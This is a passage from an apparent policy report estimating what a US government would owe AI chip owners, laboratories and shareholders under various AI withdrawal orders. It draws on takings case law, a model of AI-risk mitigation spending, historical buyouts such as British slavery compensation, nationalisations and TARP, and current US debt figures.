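Six mine owners won their claims at trial, and the government estimated its potential liability at $30–60 million. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Writing for the majority, Justice Burton stressed that officials had not occupied or used the mines, and he treated the owners' losses as incidental to lawful regulation. He conceded that disappointingly few miners had moved to mining the metals the board wanted, but the order only had to be reasonable,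 and the justices did not ask whether it had worked.

An order to switch off AI chips and leave them in place would look much like this one, but an order to surrender them would not. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government has to pay when it physically takes movable goods, just as it does for land. If 70% of the world's $700 billion of AI equipment is in the United States, owners there could claim about $490 billion for surrendering it, so most of the hardware bill could depend on whether inspectors seal the chips or remove them.

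Chip owners could argue that their case is stronger than the miners'. The gold was still in the ground when the mines reopened after nearly three years, but a chip with a five-year life would have lost more than half its value over the same period. Judges might accept that a temporary ban on a short-lived machine is close to a permanent one, or they might answer that the chip would have aged without the ban.

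### Customers and suppliers who lose a contract

In 1917 the Omnia Commercial Company held a contract to buy 18,000 tons of steel plate at well below the market price. Its founders had earned the discount by selling the steelmaker land and equipment for a mill. The government then requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918 and told it not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia claimed a loss of $990,000.

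In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the contract was property but held that the government had not taken it, because the requisition had only ended it. If ending a contract counted as a taking, the Court reasoned, the government would owe money for an "appalling number" of contracts that the war had made impossible to perform.

A government does have to pay when it takes over a customer's contract. In *Brooks-Scanlon* (1924), a wartime agency took over an unfinished ship together with the buyer's rights under the building contract. The agency got the ship early and at an old, low price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed the buyer compensation.

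If a ban ended Anthropic's $269 billion of computing contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three suppliers probably couldn't claim the lost payments from the government. But if a public agency took over Anthropic's reserved chips at Anthropic's prices, it might owe Anthropic the value of those terms.

Companies one step further away have an even weaker case. NL Industries had built an expensive fleet to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, and Carter's decision made the fleet useless. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States*, Nichols (1988) upheld a ruling that losing a customer in this way is not a taking. Memory makers, packaging plants and power companies would be in much the same position after an AI withdrawal. Suppliers, landlords and lenders of this kind account for about $1.5 trillion of the central estimate of the American market-value bill for a full shutdown, and much of Nvidia's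 $3.0 trillion loss also comes from lost sales. NL Industries also claimed that the government broke an implied contract, and Nichols left that claim for the trial court to decide.

### When the government takes over a business

The legal case for paying market value is strongest when the government seizes a business and keeps it running. In November 1942 the Army took over the Kimball laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes and kept it for three years and four months. A jury awarded the owners $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear. The owners also wanted payment for the customers they had lost, because the laundry had no other plant and had stopped serving the public.

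The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owners of a laundry temporarily seized by the Army could claim compensation for its customer relationships if they could prove what those were worth to a buyer. Such relationships are part of going-concern value, the amount by which an operating business is worth more than its land and machines. The government usually need not pay for this value when it buys a site, because the owner can take the business elsewhere, but it must pay when it takes over a waterworks or similar utility to run it. The majority extended that requirement to temporary seizures like Kimball's, where the owner can neither move nor sell the business and has to wait for its return. The four dissenters objected that the Army had no use for the laundry's customers and should not have to pay for them.

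The majority suggested estimating the value from profits above a normal return. Kimball had earned about $39,375 a year. One government expert valued its plant at $455,000. If a normal return was 6%, the plant accounted for $27,300 of the yearly profit, and the remaining $12,075 came from something else, such as loyal customers. The owners valued the plant at about $650,000, and a 6% return on that is $39,000, which leaves almost nothing. An AI company that claimed a high value for its chips could weaken its claim for the rest of the business in the same way.

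If the government seized OpenAI and Anthropic and ran them, it could owe up to about $3.1 trillion, their combined value excluding Anthropic's cash. Anthropic's operating losses would not rule out a claim, because the justices accepted that even an unprofitable business can have valuable customers. *Kimball* is much less useful to the owners of a laboratory that the government simply closes for safety reasons, because the majority counted losses from that sort of regulation among the burdens of "common citizenship".

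The case is also relevant to a pause, because the owner of property taken temporarily gets a market rent, whatever happens to the property's resale price. If the government requisitioned every American AI chip, the rent would have to cover roughly $10 billion a month in depreciation, plus a return on the owners' investment.

None of these cases gives much support for basing compensation on invested capital. Judges ask what a buyer would have paid for the property, and they treat the original investment as at most evidence of that price. A government that refunded invested capital would be making a political settlement.

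### Value that the government's own plan creates

Owners can raise their prices once they know the government has to buy their property. The leading case, *United States v. Miller* (1943), concerned land for a railway that the government had to move for a federal water project. The government committed to the project in August 1937 but did not file to take the land until December 1938. The U.S. Supreme Court excluded from the owners' compensation any increase in value that the project caused between those dates. The sums were small; the trial court had advanced each owner $850, a third of the deposit.

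The rule has a limit, which the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *United States v. Reynolds* (1970). If the government later decides to take a neighbouring plot that was outside the original plan, it must pay the higher price resulting from the project.

If the government announced that it would buy AI chips, and their price rose because factories had stopped making new ones, it could refuse to pay the increase under *Miller*. But it might have to pay the increase if its first order covered only frontier training and it later extended the order to chips that nobody had expected it to take.

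With AI, the announcement is more likely to push prices down. A 1970 federal statute directs agencies buying land to disregard any fall or rise in its value that the project causes. Congress could write the same rule into a buyout law for chips and shares. The owners of the hypothetical company whose value fell from $1,000 billion to $650 billion on the announcement could then claim the lost $350 billion as well.

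### How the form of the order changes the debt

The table applies these cases to the United States, using the central estimates. No court has ruled on an AI withdrawal. Most of the decisions are several decades old, and a modern court might depart from them.

| Order | Closest case | What the government might owe |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt, owners keep their chips | *Central Eureka* | probably nothing |
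| Chips switched off, owners keep them | *Central Eureka*, *Allied-General* | nothing, or up to about $490 billion if judges treat it as a taking |
| Chips surrendered to the government | *Horne* | about $490 billion |
| Laboratories seized and kept running | *Kimball* | up to about $3.1 trillion |
| Suppliers' contracts ended by a ban | *Omnia*, *NL Industries* | probably nothing |

Even owners with a good claim would wait a long time. The gold miners got their final ruling 16 years after the order, and Allied-General's appeal failed more than ten years after Carter's announcement. Owners who win at trial may still lose on appeal. A court awarded the owners of a fishing vessel $37.3 million in 2003, but the following year Schall (2004), in *American Pelagic Fishing Company, L.P. v. United States*, overturned the award because the owners had lost no legally protected property right.

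### Property protection in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights similarly distinguishes depriving people of property from controlling how they use it, but it allows more scope for partial compensation. When a state deprives someone of property, it normally has to pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. It can pay less than market value if it has a strong public purpose, as the European Court of Human Rights held in *James v. United Kingdom* (1986). In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), the court accepted compensation for shipbuilding and aircraft companies based on what their shares would have been worth in 1973–74, although they were nationalised in 1977. A European government could probably therefore base compensation for AI companies on their value at a date before the buyout.

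Judges reviewing a control on use ask whether the state has struck a fair balance, and compensation is one factor they weigh. In 2016, Germany's Constitutional Court reviewed the country's accelerated exit from nuclear power and found no expropriation, because the state had not acquired the plants. It still required some compensation, including for investments that owners had made in the few months when the law allowed their reactors a longer life. This is the closest any of these courts has come to requiring a government to pay the invested-capital bill, though the court's reasoning about investments covers only money that owners spent in reliance on a particular law.

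### The price of consent

A buyout meant to end opposition has to satisfy the people who can block the withdrawal, and a court award is a poor guide to what they would accept. Courts deliberately ignore their bargaining power. Boyd's law-review comment on *United States v. Fuller* (1973) describes the "hold-up" price as speculation about what the government can be forced to pay, which courts exclude from fair market value. The comment also lists real losses that market value leaves out, such as lost profits, goodwill and moving costs. Owners can ask for all of these in a negotiation.

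Suppose an owner would lose *L* if the withdrawal went ahead. The owner can spend *F* on lobbying and lawsuits to stop it, but thinks it will go ahead anyway with probability *q*, in which case a court will award *C*. An owner who cares only about the average outcome will drop the fight for:

Minimum payment = (1 − *q*) × *L* + *q* × *C* − *F*

Here are some results for an invented owner who would lose $100 billion and would spend $1 billion on the fight.

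| Chance that the order goes ahead anyway | Expected court award, $ billion | Minimum payment, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 79 |
| 60% | 0 | 39 |
| 95% | 0 | 4 |
| 60% | 50 | 69 |
| 100% | 50 | 49 |

Getting the owner's consent usually costs more than what the government legally owes, because the owner still has some hope of stopping the order. In the last row, the owner has no such hope and would accept slightly less to avoid going to court. Delay and uncertainty in the courts would increase that discount.

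Shareholders would compare any offer with their loss of market value. If the law required no compensation and they saw a 60% chance of a full shutdown, the American companies' owners would want about $4.1 trillion, ignoring the cost of fighting it. If they saw a 95% chance, they would accept about $500 billion. The $760 billion hardware bill, shared out in proportion to losses, would satisfy them only if they put the chance at 93% or more. A frightening accident could cut the amount they would accept by trillions of dollars by convincing them that a shutdown was coming.

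A government could save money by paying only the owners with enough influence to stop the withdrawal, but this would be unfair to the other owners and would reward lobbying. Requiring every owner's agreement would be worse, because the last one to sign could demand nearly everything the deal was worth to the public. Compulsory purchase prevents this, so a government would bargain best if it already had the legal power to take the chips.

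Money would not win over every opponent. Paying Nvidia's shareholders would not compensate a firm that has rebuilt its work around AI, or reassure a general who fears that a rival country will carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A joint American and Chinese halt that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. They suggest offering other countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure to join, and using sanctions where that fails. Without an international agreement of this kind, buying out American companies would improve safety very little.

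### What avoiding the danger is worth

The law and the price of consent both concern how much owners could get. The most a government should be willing to pay depends on how much danger the withdrawal removes. Stanford economist Charles Jones offers a way to estimate that maximum in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, through lower economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If AI is at least that dangerous, similar spending could make sense. He also uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. American estimates are around $10 million. At that value, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death.

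In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. Each extra dollar of mitigation lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than the one before, and they should stop when the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. That condition can be written as:

Mitigation ÷ consumption = *e* × *r* × *v*

Here *r* is the risk that remains, *v* is the value of a life divided by a person's consumption over the period, and *e* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

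The following table applies the condition to assumed numbers. In it, the catastrophe would happen at most once, after ten years of spending, and consumption is about $90,000 per person a year, so a life is worth about 11 decades of one person's consumption.

| Remaining risk | Yearly spending if *e* = 0.1 | Yearly spending if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% of GDP | 0.6% of GDP |
| 1% | 1.1% of GDP | 5.3% of GDP |
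| 10% | 10% of GDP | 36% of GDP |

Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in many cases, even if people place no value on future generations. Giving weight to those generations raises the amount. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $310 billion a year, assuming GDP of $31 trillion.

The result depends most on the size of the risk and on how much spending reduces it, and nobody knows either precisely. The risk could easily be far above 1%. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive as giving a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong. The right amount to spend is close to zero if money does almost nothing to reduce the danger, and small if the first few billion dollars remove nearly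 all of the danger that money can remove. Very large spending makes sense only between those extremes, where spending beyond the first few billion still reduces the danger substantially.

### Why compensation needs a different test

Jones's mitigation spending uses up real resources. A researcher who works on AI safety cannot design bridges at the same time, so each dollar spent costs society about a dollar. Compensation mainly transfers money from one group to another, so his percentages do not set an upper limit on a buyout. A government could reasonably pay much more than 1% of GDP in compensation if it could raise the money.

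If we assume that higher taxes cause 25 cents of economic drag for each dollar raised, raising the money for the full American market-value bill for a full shutdown would cost society about $2.6 trillion, and raising it for the hardware bill would cost $190 billion. With about 344 million Americans and a value of $10 million per life, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about $34 trillion to Americans alone. A reduction of 0.08 percentage points would therefore justify the tax drag of the larger bill, and 0.006 would justify that of the hardware bill.

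Those thresholds cover only the payment. Mitigation spending in Jones's model lowers the risk directly, whereas compensation helps only by making a withdrawal more likely, quicker or more complete. If a withdrawal would remove one percentage point of risk, a benefit worth $34 trillion, and compensation raised the chance of it happening from 60% to 95%, the payment would be worth 35% of that benefit, or about $12 trillion, minus 35% of the cost of the withdrawal itself.

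### Benefits that a withdrawal gives up

The largest real loss from a withdrawal may be the good that AI would have done. Scher and colleagues list forgone AI capabilities among the drawbacks of their proposal.

The $10.3 trillion that owners of American companies would lose in a full shutdown measures only their expected profits. It overstates society's loss where those profits would have come at the expense of other companies. But it leaves out the losses of users, who could gain far more from AI than its owners do.

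If users' future gains are worth as much as the owners' loss, a permanent full shutdown costs about $23 trillion, including the tax cost of full compensation. To be worthwhile for Americans, it would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.7 percentage points. If those gains are worth ten times the owners' loss, the cost is $116 trillion and the threshold rises to 3.4 points. Both thresholds are below the 10% risk that many researchers report, but the higher one is well above the 1% in Jones's example.

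If a shutdown only postponed all these benefits by ten years, and people discount the future at 5% a year, it would cost about 39% as much. The thresholds would fall to roughly 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. However, the shutdown might only postpone the danger too, unless researchers used the time to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

AI might also save lives, which count at the same $10 million each. About 3 million Americans die every year. If better medicines from advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would cost about $3 trillion, and a ten-year delay would cost as much as a 0.9-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. Many of the people saved would be old, so valuing remaining years of life instead of lives would give a lower figure. A training halt would give up less than a full shutdown, but it would still postpone any cure that depends on a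 better model.

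## The largest compensation and rescue packages in history

Even if a withdrawal did society more good than harm, it could require more money than any government has ever paid to owners. Past packages give some idea of what governments have managed to pay, and how. Some compensated owners for property that a government banned or bought. Others settled war contracts that were no longer needed, or supported companies and their workers through a crisis.

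| Package | Nominal sum | Share of GDP | Share of annual government spending | Form of payment | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Property banned or bought** | | | | | |
| Britain's slaveholders, 1833 | £20 million | 5% | 40% | Cash and government stock | End of legal ownership of over 800,000 people |
| British nationalisations, 1945–51 | about £2.7 billion | about 23% | about 80% | Government-backed stock | Mines, railways, power, gas, steel, the Bank of England |
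| US tobacco buyout, 2004 | $9.6 billion | 0.08% | 0.4% | Ten yearly instalments | Rights to grow and sell tobacco |
| Coal phase-outs, 21 countries | $209 billion planned | up to 0.6% a year | – | Mostly aid to regions and governments | Earlier closure of coal plants and mines |
| **Cancelled contracts** | | | | | |
| US war contracts, 1944 onwards | about $65 billion cancelled, far less paid | 29% | 70% | Cash settlements | Release from orders for weapons and supplies |
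| **Rescues and income support** | | | | | |
| Troubled Asset Relief Program, 2008 | $700 billion authorised, $443 billion spent | 4.7%; 3.0% | 23%; 15% | Share purchases and loans | Stakes in banks, an insurer and carmakers; mortgage relief |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from 2008 | $191 billion spent | 1.3% | 6% | Purchase of preferred shares | Survival of two mortgage companies |
| US Paycheck Protection Program, 2020–21 | about $800 billion | 3.8% | 12% | Forgivable loans | Wages and overheads at small firms |

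The percentages show each sum as a share of one year's GDP and of one year's central government spending, even where the payments were spread over a decade. The amounts for the nationalisations, the tobacco buyout, the war contracts and the rescues are rounded. The nationalisation figures are the least certain.

### Britain's £20 million

The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 freed more than 800,000 people in the British Empire, and Parliament granted £20 million to those who had legally owned them. The freed people received no compensation, as Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020) points out.

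The sum was about 40% of the government's annual spending, according to HM Treasury's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2018), a reply to a public enquiry. Goldin's *The Economics of Emancipation* (1973) puts it at about one-twentieth of national product. The two figures are compatible because the government then spent only about an eighth of national product. Britain was also already heavily in debt. Bond Vigilantes' *The 2nd largest bailout in British history and its economic effects*, an investment firm's blog post, puts the debt at 155% of GDP in 1835, with debt service taking half of government spending.

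The government borrowed £15 million through a syndicate of London financiers to pay owners in cash. It paid them the other £5 million in new government stock bearing 3.5% interest. Payments began in August 1835, two years after the Act, and continued until 1843. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) traced £3.4 million of the stock and found that the recipients and their agents had sold almost all of it by 1844. Paying in stock meant the Treasury did not have to raise that £5 million in cash, but other investors still had to supply the cash when owners sold.

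Awards to slave owners averaged about £21 per enslaved person in Barbados and £31 in Mauritius (calculated from Anson and Bennett's figures). Owners did not negotiate individual market prices, and Goldin thinks the total probably fell short of full compensation. Part of the difference came from the freed people themselves, whom Parliament required to work for their former owners without pay, for up to six years under the law and four in practice.

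No other compensation for abolition came close in size. Beauvois's *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition* lists a French payment equivalent to £5 million in 1848, and most of the others were below £2 million. The exception was Saint-Domingue, where the people who had freed themselves founded Haiti, which had to pay France £3.6 million for the former owners.

Britain redeemed the last bond connected with the loan in 2015. HM Treasury attributes the delay to the type of bond, which had no fixed repayment date, rather than to the amount borrowed. Investors could have taken their money back at earlier conversions, and Full Fact reports that nobody knows how much of the original loan was outstanding by 2015.

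### Nationalised industries and tobacco quotas

Between 1945 and 1951, Britain's Labour government took over the Bank of England, coal, railways, electricity, gas and steel. It compensated the owners with stock paying around 3% interest. Railway shareholders, for example, received stock based on the recent market price of their shares. The programme cost more than a fifth of GDP, the largest share of any completed purchase in the table.

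The government could manage such a large sum because it paid the owners in government stock, raising hardly any cash, and because it acquired working industries whose customers were supposed to cover the interest. The owners bore the risk that interest rates would rise, which few of them can have wanted. Rates did rise in later years, and the market price of their stock fell.

A government could use this method for an AI buyout after a training halt, because laboratories and data centres would still have paying customers. After a full AI shutdown, the government would own chips that nobody could use, and taxpayers would have to pay all the interest.

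The American tobacco buyout was far smaller, but its design is closer to a withdrawal. Since the 1930s, federal quotas had limited who could grow tobacco and how much, and the quotas had become valuable property. Congress abolished them in 2004. It paid quota owners $7 and growers $3 for each pound of quota, over ten years, and recovered the money through a levy on cigarette makers and importers. These companies could afford the levy partly because tobacco leaf became cheaper without quotas. An AI withdrawal would leave fewer companies in the industry that benefit from it and could be taxed to fund it.

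### Coal phase-outs

*Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2024) is the best modern count of what governments offer for withdrawing a technology. The researchers identified 43 countries that had promised to stop burning coal for power by a set date. They searched laws, budgets and official plans for compensation to those affected, counting public money but not private investment, and checked their list with outside experts.

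The study found 24 countries with compensation policies and could estimate the amounts for 21 of them. Where the evidence was uncertain, the low estimate included only money confirmed in official sources, the high estimate added money reported elsewhere, and the central estimate was the average of the two. The total is $209 billion in 2020 prices, with a range of $163–258 billion.

Much of that money is not yet firmly promised. Wealthy countries have agreed to help Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa through Just Energy Transition Partnerships, which account for $107 billion of the total. Donors have committed only $25 billion of this, over three to five years. Nacke and colleagues get the rest by assuming that support for Indonesia and Vietnam continues until those countries close their last plants. Without that assumption, the worldwide total falls to $127 billion.

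Coal companies receive a fairly small part of the money. Outside the partnerships, 65% goes to regional development, 23% to the owners of mines and power plants, and 6% to unemployment benefits and retraining. Coal "compensation" therefore covers much more than any of the three AI bills, which include only owners and investors, so the $23 billion for companies is the better comparison.

Nacke and colleagues also asked what it would cost to pay China and India on the same terms. They first estimated how much carbon dioxide each country's plants would emit if they closed at the usual age. They subtracted the emissions allowed on a path to limit warming to 2°C, which left 64 billion tonnes to avoid. Existing policies pay an average of $37.50 for each tonne avoided, so:

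64 billion tonnes × $37.50 = $2.4 trillion

For a 1.5°C path, the answer is $3.2 trillion. The uncertainty is large, with a range of $1.9–6.1 trillion for the 2°C path alone.

The average combines very different rates. Indonesia and Vietnam would get about $89 a tonne, while the countries outside the partnerships plan to pay about $22 (both calculated from Nacke and colleagues' totals). China and India would need $1.4 trillion for the 2°C path at the lower rate and $5.7 trillion at the higher rate. The appropriate rate depends on how old the plants are, who pays, and how hard each government bargains.

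All the countries with large coal fleets and ambitious phase-out pledges offer compensation. Nacke and colleagues take this as evidence that rapid phase-outs require it, which seems plausible, though they cannot observe what those countries would have done without the money. Domestic funding never exceeds 0.1% of GDP a year, because governments spread it over a decade or more. An emergency withdrawal of AI would not allow such a long schedule unless owners accepted payment in instalments.

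### War contracts cancelled after 1944

As the Second World War ended, the American government had tens of billions of dollars of weapons and supplies on order. It had to cancel these orders quickly without bankrupting the manufacturers or leaving factories full of half-made shells. Under the Contract Settlement Act of 1944, contractors could recover their costs and a reasonable profit on work they had already done, but not the profit they would have made on the rest. They could also get partial payments and loans while officials examined their claims.

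Suppose a hypothetical manufacturer had spent $30 million on a $100 million order when the government cancelled it. With a 6% profit on that work, its claim would be $31.8 million. If it could sell the leftover materials for $5 million, the government would owe it $26.8 million. Because the government owed manufacturers for the work they had done and not for the full order, it could cancel about $65 billion of orders for only a small part of that sum.

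The hardware bill covers AI chip orders in much the same way, counting what suppliers have already spent but not the profits they expected. The Act is also a useful precedent for speed, because it allowed manufacturers to be paid in part before the final amount was agreed. The legal position was different, however, because the government had placed the war orders itself and owed its contractors compensation for cancelling them, whereas it has no contract with Nvidia's suppliers.

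### What the rescues really cost

Headlines about rescues usually give the sum that lawmakers authorised, which can be far from what a government spends or eventually loses.

In October 2008, Congress authorised $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), and later cut the limit to $475 billion. The Treasury spent about $443 billion on shares in banks, the insurer AIG and carmakers, and on help for homeowners. Banks and other companies repaid most of the money and also paid dividends and interest, so the net cost was about $31 billion, or 7% of the amount spent.

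Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee home loans. The US government took control of both in September 2008, when they were close to failure. The Treasury eventually promised them up to $445 billion, of which they drew $191 billion. By 2019 they had paid the Treasury about $301 billion in dividends. The government rescued the companies without buying out their shareholders, who kept their shares but lost nearly all the value.

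Little of the pandemic aid was repaid, because Congress never meant it to be. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, banks lent about $800 billion of public money to small firms, and the government forgave more than 90% of the loans. Firms got the money within weeks, but economists have estimated that only about a quarter to a third of it went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Another programme, for medium-sized companies, could have supported $600 billion of lending but made only about $17 billion of loans.

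TARP is a poor guide to the net cost of a buyout. The Treasury recovered its money because banks and carmakers became more valuable again after the panic. A government could likewise recover its money if it bought AI shares during a training halt and investors had overreacted. But chips that remained illegal to use would not regain their value even if the market recovered.

### Goldin's buyout of American slaveholders

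The best-studied buyout far beyond a government's normal budget never took place. Goldin calculated what it would have cost the U.S. federal government to buy the freedom of the nearly four million people enslaved in the country in 1860, all at once.

She adjusted prices from New Orleans bills of sale for age and sex, and arrived at a total of about $2.7 billion. An earlier estimate was about $1 billion higher, partly because it used another sample from the same records, in which prices for young adults were about 25% above hers. Branch's *Could Thomas Jefferson Have Ended Slavery?* used a simpler method and got $2.67 billion.

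Goldin argued that a government buying the freedom of enslaved people would not drive up the price. Large purchases normally do, because each sale leaves less for other buyers, but the freed people would still be part of the workforce, so labour would not become scarcer, and the government would free everyone on the same day. A government that bought AI chips in stages and switched them off would drive up the price, because each purchase would make the remaining chips scarcer.

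The sum was about 64% of a year's national product, which Creative Loafing, a newspaper that summarised Goldin's work, put at $4.2 billion. It was also more than 40 times the federal government's annual spending of roughly $63 million, so no treasury could have paid it in cash.

Goldin therefore assumed that owners would receive 30-year bonds. Bills that Congress debated during the Civil War mostly offered 5% interest, but she used 6% to avoid understating the cost. Repaying $2.7 billion in equal installments would have cost $195.5 million a year. That came to $7.25 for each of the 26.9 million white Americans, about 5% of an average income of $141.

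She also considered refunding southerners for their share of the tax, so that slaveholders would not help to pay for their own compensation. She puts the cost to everyone else at $9.66 a head, or almost 7% of income. (Her figure of 20% for the Confederacy's share of the population implies about $9.06.)

The federal government of 1860 had never collected a tax close to 5% of income. The yearly payment alone would have been three times its budget. The economic historian Ransom reports that a buyout would have tripled federal spending even if Congress had spread the payments over 25 years. Including the interest in Goldin's plan, spending would have roughly quadrupled.

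### How gradual schemes lowered the price

Most northern states had ended slavery gradually. They freed children born after a certain date but made them work for their mother's owner until their twenties. Goldin calculated how this affected the owner's loss by discounting future sums at 10% a year, about the return slaveholders earned.

Suppose a slave owner could sell a 25-year-old for $1,000. Freeing that person immediately would cost the owner $1,000. A law freeing a newborn at 25 would cost the owner the same amount 25 years later, worth about $92 today at a 10% discount rate, and the owner would have the child's labour until then. On an interpretation that Goldin reports, legislators in New York and New Jersey chose ages at which this labour roughly paid for the child's upbringing, so owners of newborns lost little and taxpayers did not have to compensate them.

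Goldin modelled a scheme for 1860 in which the first enslaved people would go free at 25, in 1885. A related option was to buy only the freedom of children not yet born. Branch reports Goldin's estimate that owners' rights to future children made up 7.2% of the total value of enslaved people. Buying those rights would have cost about $195 million, or three years of federal spending, but a government able to borrow could have raised that much.

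These schemes were cheap because they shifted the financial burden of emancipation onto enslaved people, who had to do years of unpaid work (Bunk, *Troubled Indemnity*). The schemes also gave owners time to evade the law. New York had 20,343 enslaved people in 1800 and 10,088 in 1820. Goldin calculates that, allowing for normal population growth, about 19,000 had been freed, abandoned as children or smuggled to states where slavery was still legal. AI chips are much easier to move than people, so their owners could also use a long notice period to ship them abroad.

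Waiting made a full buyout of enslaved people more expensive. Branch estimates that it would have cost $223 million in 1805, about 17 times a year's federal taxes. The price then rose twelvefold in 55 years as the enslaved population and the cotton economy grew. Buying only the freedom of unborn children would have cost about $16 million in 1805. Interest would have been just under $1 million a year, and the government had a yearly surplus of about $4 million. Branch suggests it could also have paid in western land, although Native Americans had claims to that land. The price of the full buyout rose by less than 5% a year on average, whereas the AI hardware bill could grow by more than 70% in 2027.

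### Why there was no deal

The Civil War cost much more than the buyout would have. Ransom cites an estimate by Goldin and Frank Lewis of $6.6 billion in direct costs, made up of $3.3 billion in government spending, $1.8 billion for deaths and injuries and $1.5 billion for destruction in the South. Branch notes that the buyout would have moved money between Americans, while most of the war's cost was in resources that were used up.

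Neither side could know that in 1860. Ransom also cites the historian Gerald Gunderson, who put the cost of the war and of a buyout in the same range, about $2.5–3.7 billion. Ransom adds that people who wanted to end slavery were unwilling to pay so much, and that nobody had a way to divide the cost.

Paying market value might not have won consent either. Goldin concedes that if everyone had known what a war would cost, the South could have held out for a much larger sum. Creative Loafing argues that southern leaders would probably have refused any offer, because it would have paid them to dismantle their own society. In other countries, it argues, the decision to free enslaved people came from above, but southern politicians had spent decades preventing such a decision.

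Once the Civil War began, at least some slaveholders were willing to accept less money. In 1862 Congress set aside $1 million to compensate slaveholders in Washington, D.C., about $300 for each enslaved person, which was less than half the 1860 price. Owners readily accepted, and Goldin thinks they probably feared expropriation. President Lincoln argued that 87 days of war spending would pay owners $400 for each person enslaved in the capital and four border states. According to Bunk, a resolution in April 1862 allocated $180 million for border states that adopted gradual emancipation. None of them accepted, even during the war, so a credible threat doesn't always get owners to agree.

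### The packages at the size of today's economy

The modern value of an old sum depends heavily on how it is converted. Full Fact puts Britain's £20 million at £2.4 billion if it grows with prices, £17 billion if it grows with incomes, and over £100 billion if it grows with GDP per person. Share of GDP is the most useful measure here because it relates the sum to what a country produces. The table applies historical shares to the American GDP of $31 trillion assumed earlier, and includes the three central bills for a full AI shutdown in the United States.

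| Package or bill | Share of GDP | At today's US GDP, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware bill** | 2.5% | **760** |
| **Invested-capital bill** | 2.8% | **870** |
| TARP, sum spent | 3.0% | 930 |
| TARP, sum authorised | 4.7% | 1,470 |
| Britain's slaveholders | 5% | 1,550 |
| British nationalisations | about 23% | about 7,000 |
| **Market-value bill** | 33% | **10,300** |
| Goldin's buyout, never paid | 64% | 19,900 |

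On this scale, the hardware bill and the invested-capital bill are each smaller than TARP's spending and about half of what Britain paid its slaveholders. The market-value bill is larger than every completed package in the table. The central market-value bill for an American training halt, $4.6 trillion, would rank between the slaveholders' compensation and the nationalisations.

The AI bills look smaller still as a share of government spending, because modern governments spend a much larger share of GDP. Federal spending is about $7 trillion a year. A payment equal to 40% of it, like Britain's in 1833, would be $2.8 trillion, more than three times the invested-capital bill. However, much of a modern budget goes to pensions and health care that governments find hard to cut, so a large budget does not mean a lot of money is available.

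### The buyouts missing from the record

A list of completed packages is a biased sample, because governments mostly do not attempt buyouts they cannot afford. Such a list omits the emancipations in the southern United States and Brazil, where slaveholders were not paid. Southern slaveholders had held about six times as many people as slaveholders in Britain's American colonies, and Brazil freed 1.5 million people. Cost alone may not explain the lack of payment, since defeat in the Civil War had ended the southerners' bargaining power and Brazil had already freed children gradually.

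The coal figures have a similar gap. They cover South Africa and the countries that have agreed to stop using coal, but not China and India, which have made no such promise and would need far more money. If the countries with the cheapest exits committed first, an average based on them may be too low for China and India. Small cases can also be missing from the record because no compensation was offered. This was true of twenty countries with coal pledges, mostly because they had few plants and little or no mining.

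No government has completed a package as large as the market-value bill, so such a payment is untested in an emergency, though it might still be possible. The British nationalisations, the nearest precedent in size, took six years and left the government with industries that could help to pay the interest.

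## What governments could borrow, and how they could pay

The United States would face most of the bill, because most of the companies and hardware are there. Whether it could pay depends on its fiscal capacity, meaning how much it can borrow or tax without losing lenders' confidence or exceeding its legal authority. It can borrow more than any other government, but in late 2026 it was already borrowing heavily, at higher interest rates than it had paid for most of the previous two decades.

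### American debt and interest costs

In the fiscal year to September 2026, the US federal government spent $7.4 trillion and collected $5.4 trillion, according to Reporter.gr's *Το δημοσιονομικό έλλειμμα των ΗΠΑ εκτινάσσεται σχεδόν στα $2 τρισ*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The deficit was 6.2% of GDP, against a 50-year average of 3.8%, according to Congressional Budget Office figures cited in Pringle's *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (2026). Interest on the public debt cost $1.14 trillion, about a fifth of revenue. Interest now exceeds defence spending, according to the head of a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, cited in Rainey's *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (2026).

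US government debt has two common totals. The Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects the debt held by outside investors and the central bank at about $32 trillion, or 100.6% of GDP. *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown* (Pringle, 2026) gives a larger total of $40.62 trillion on 27 November, which includes what the government owes to its own pension and other funds. The legal debt limit applies to this larger total.

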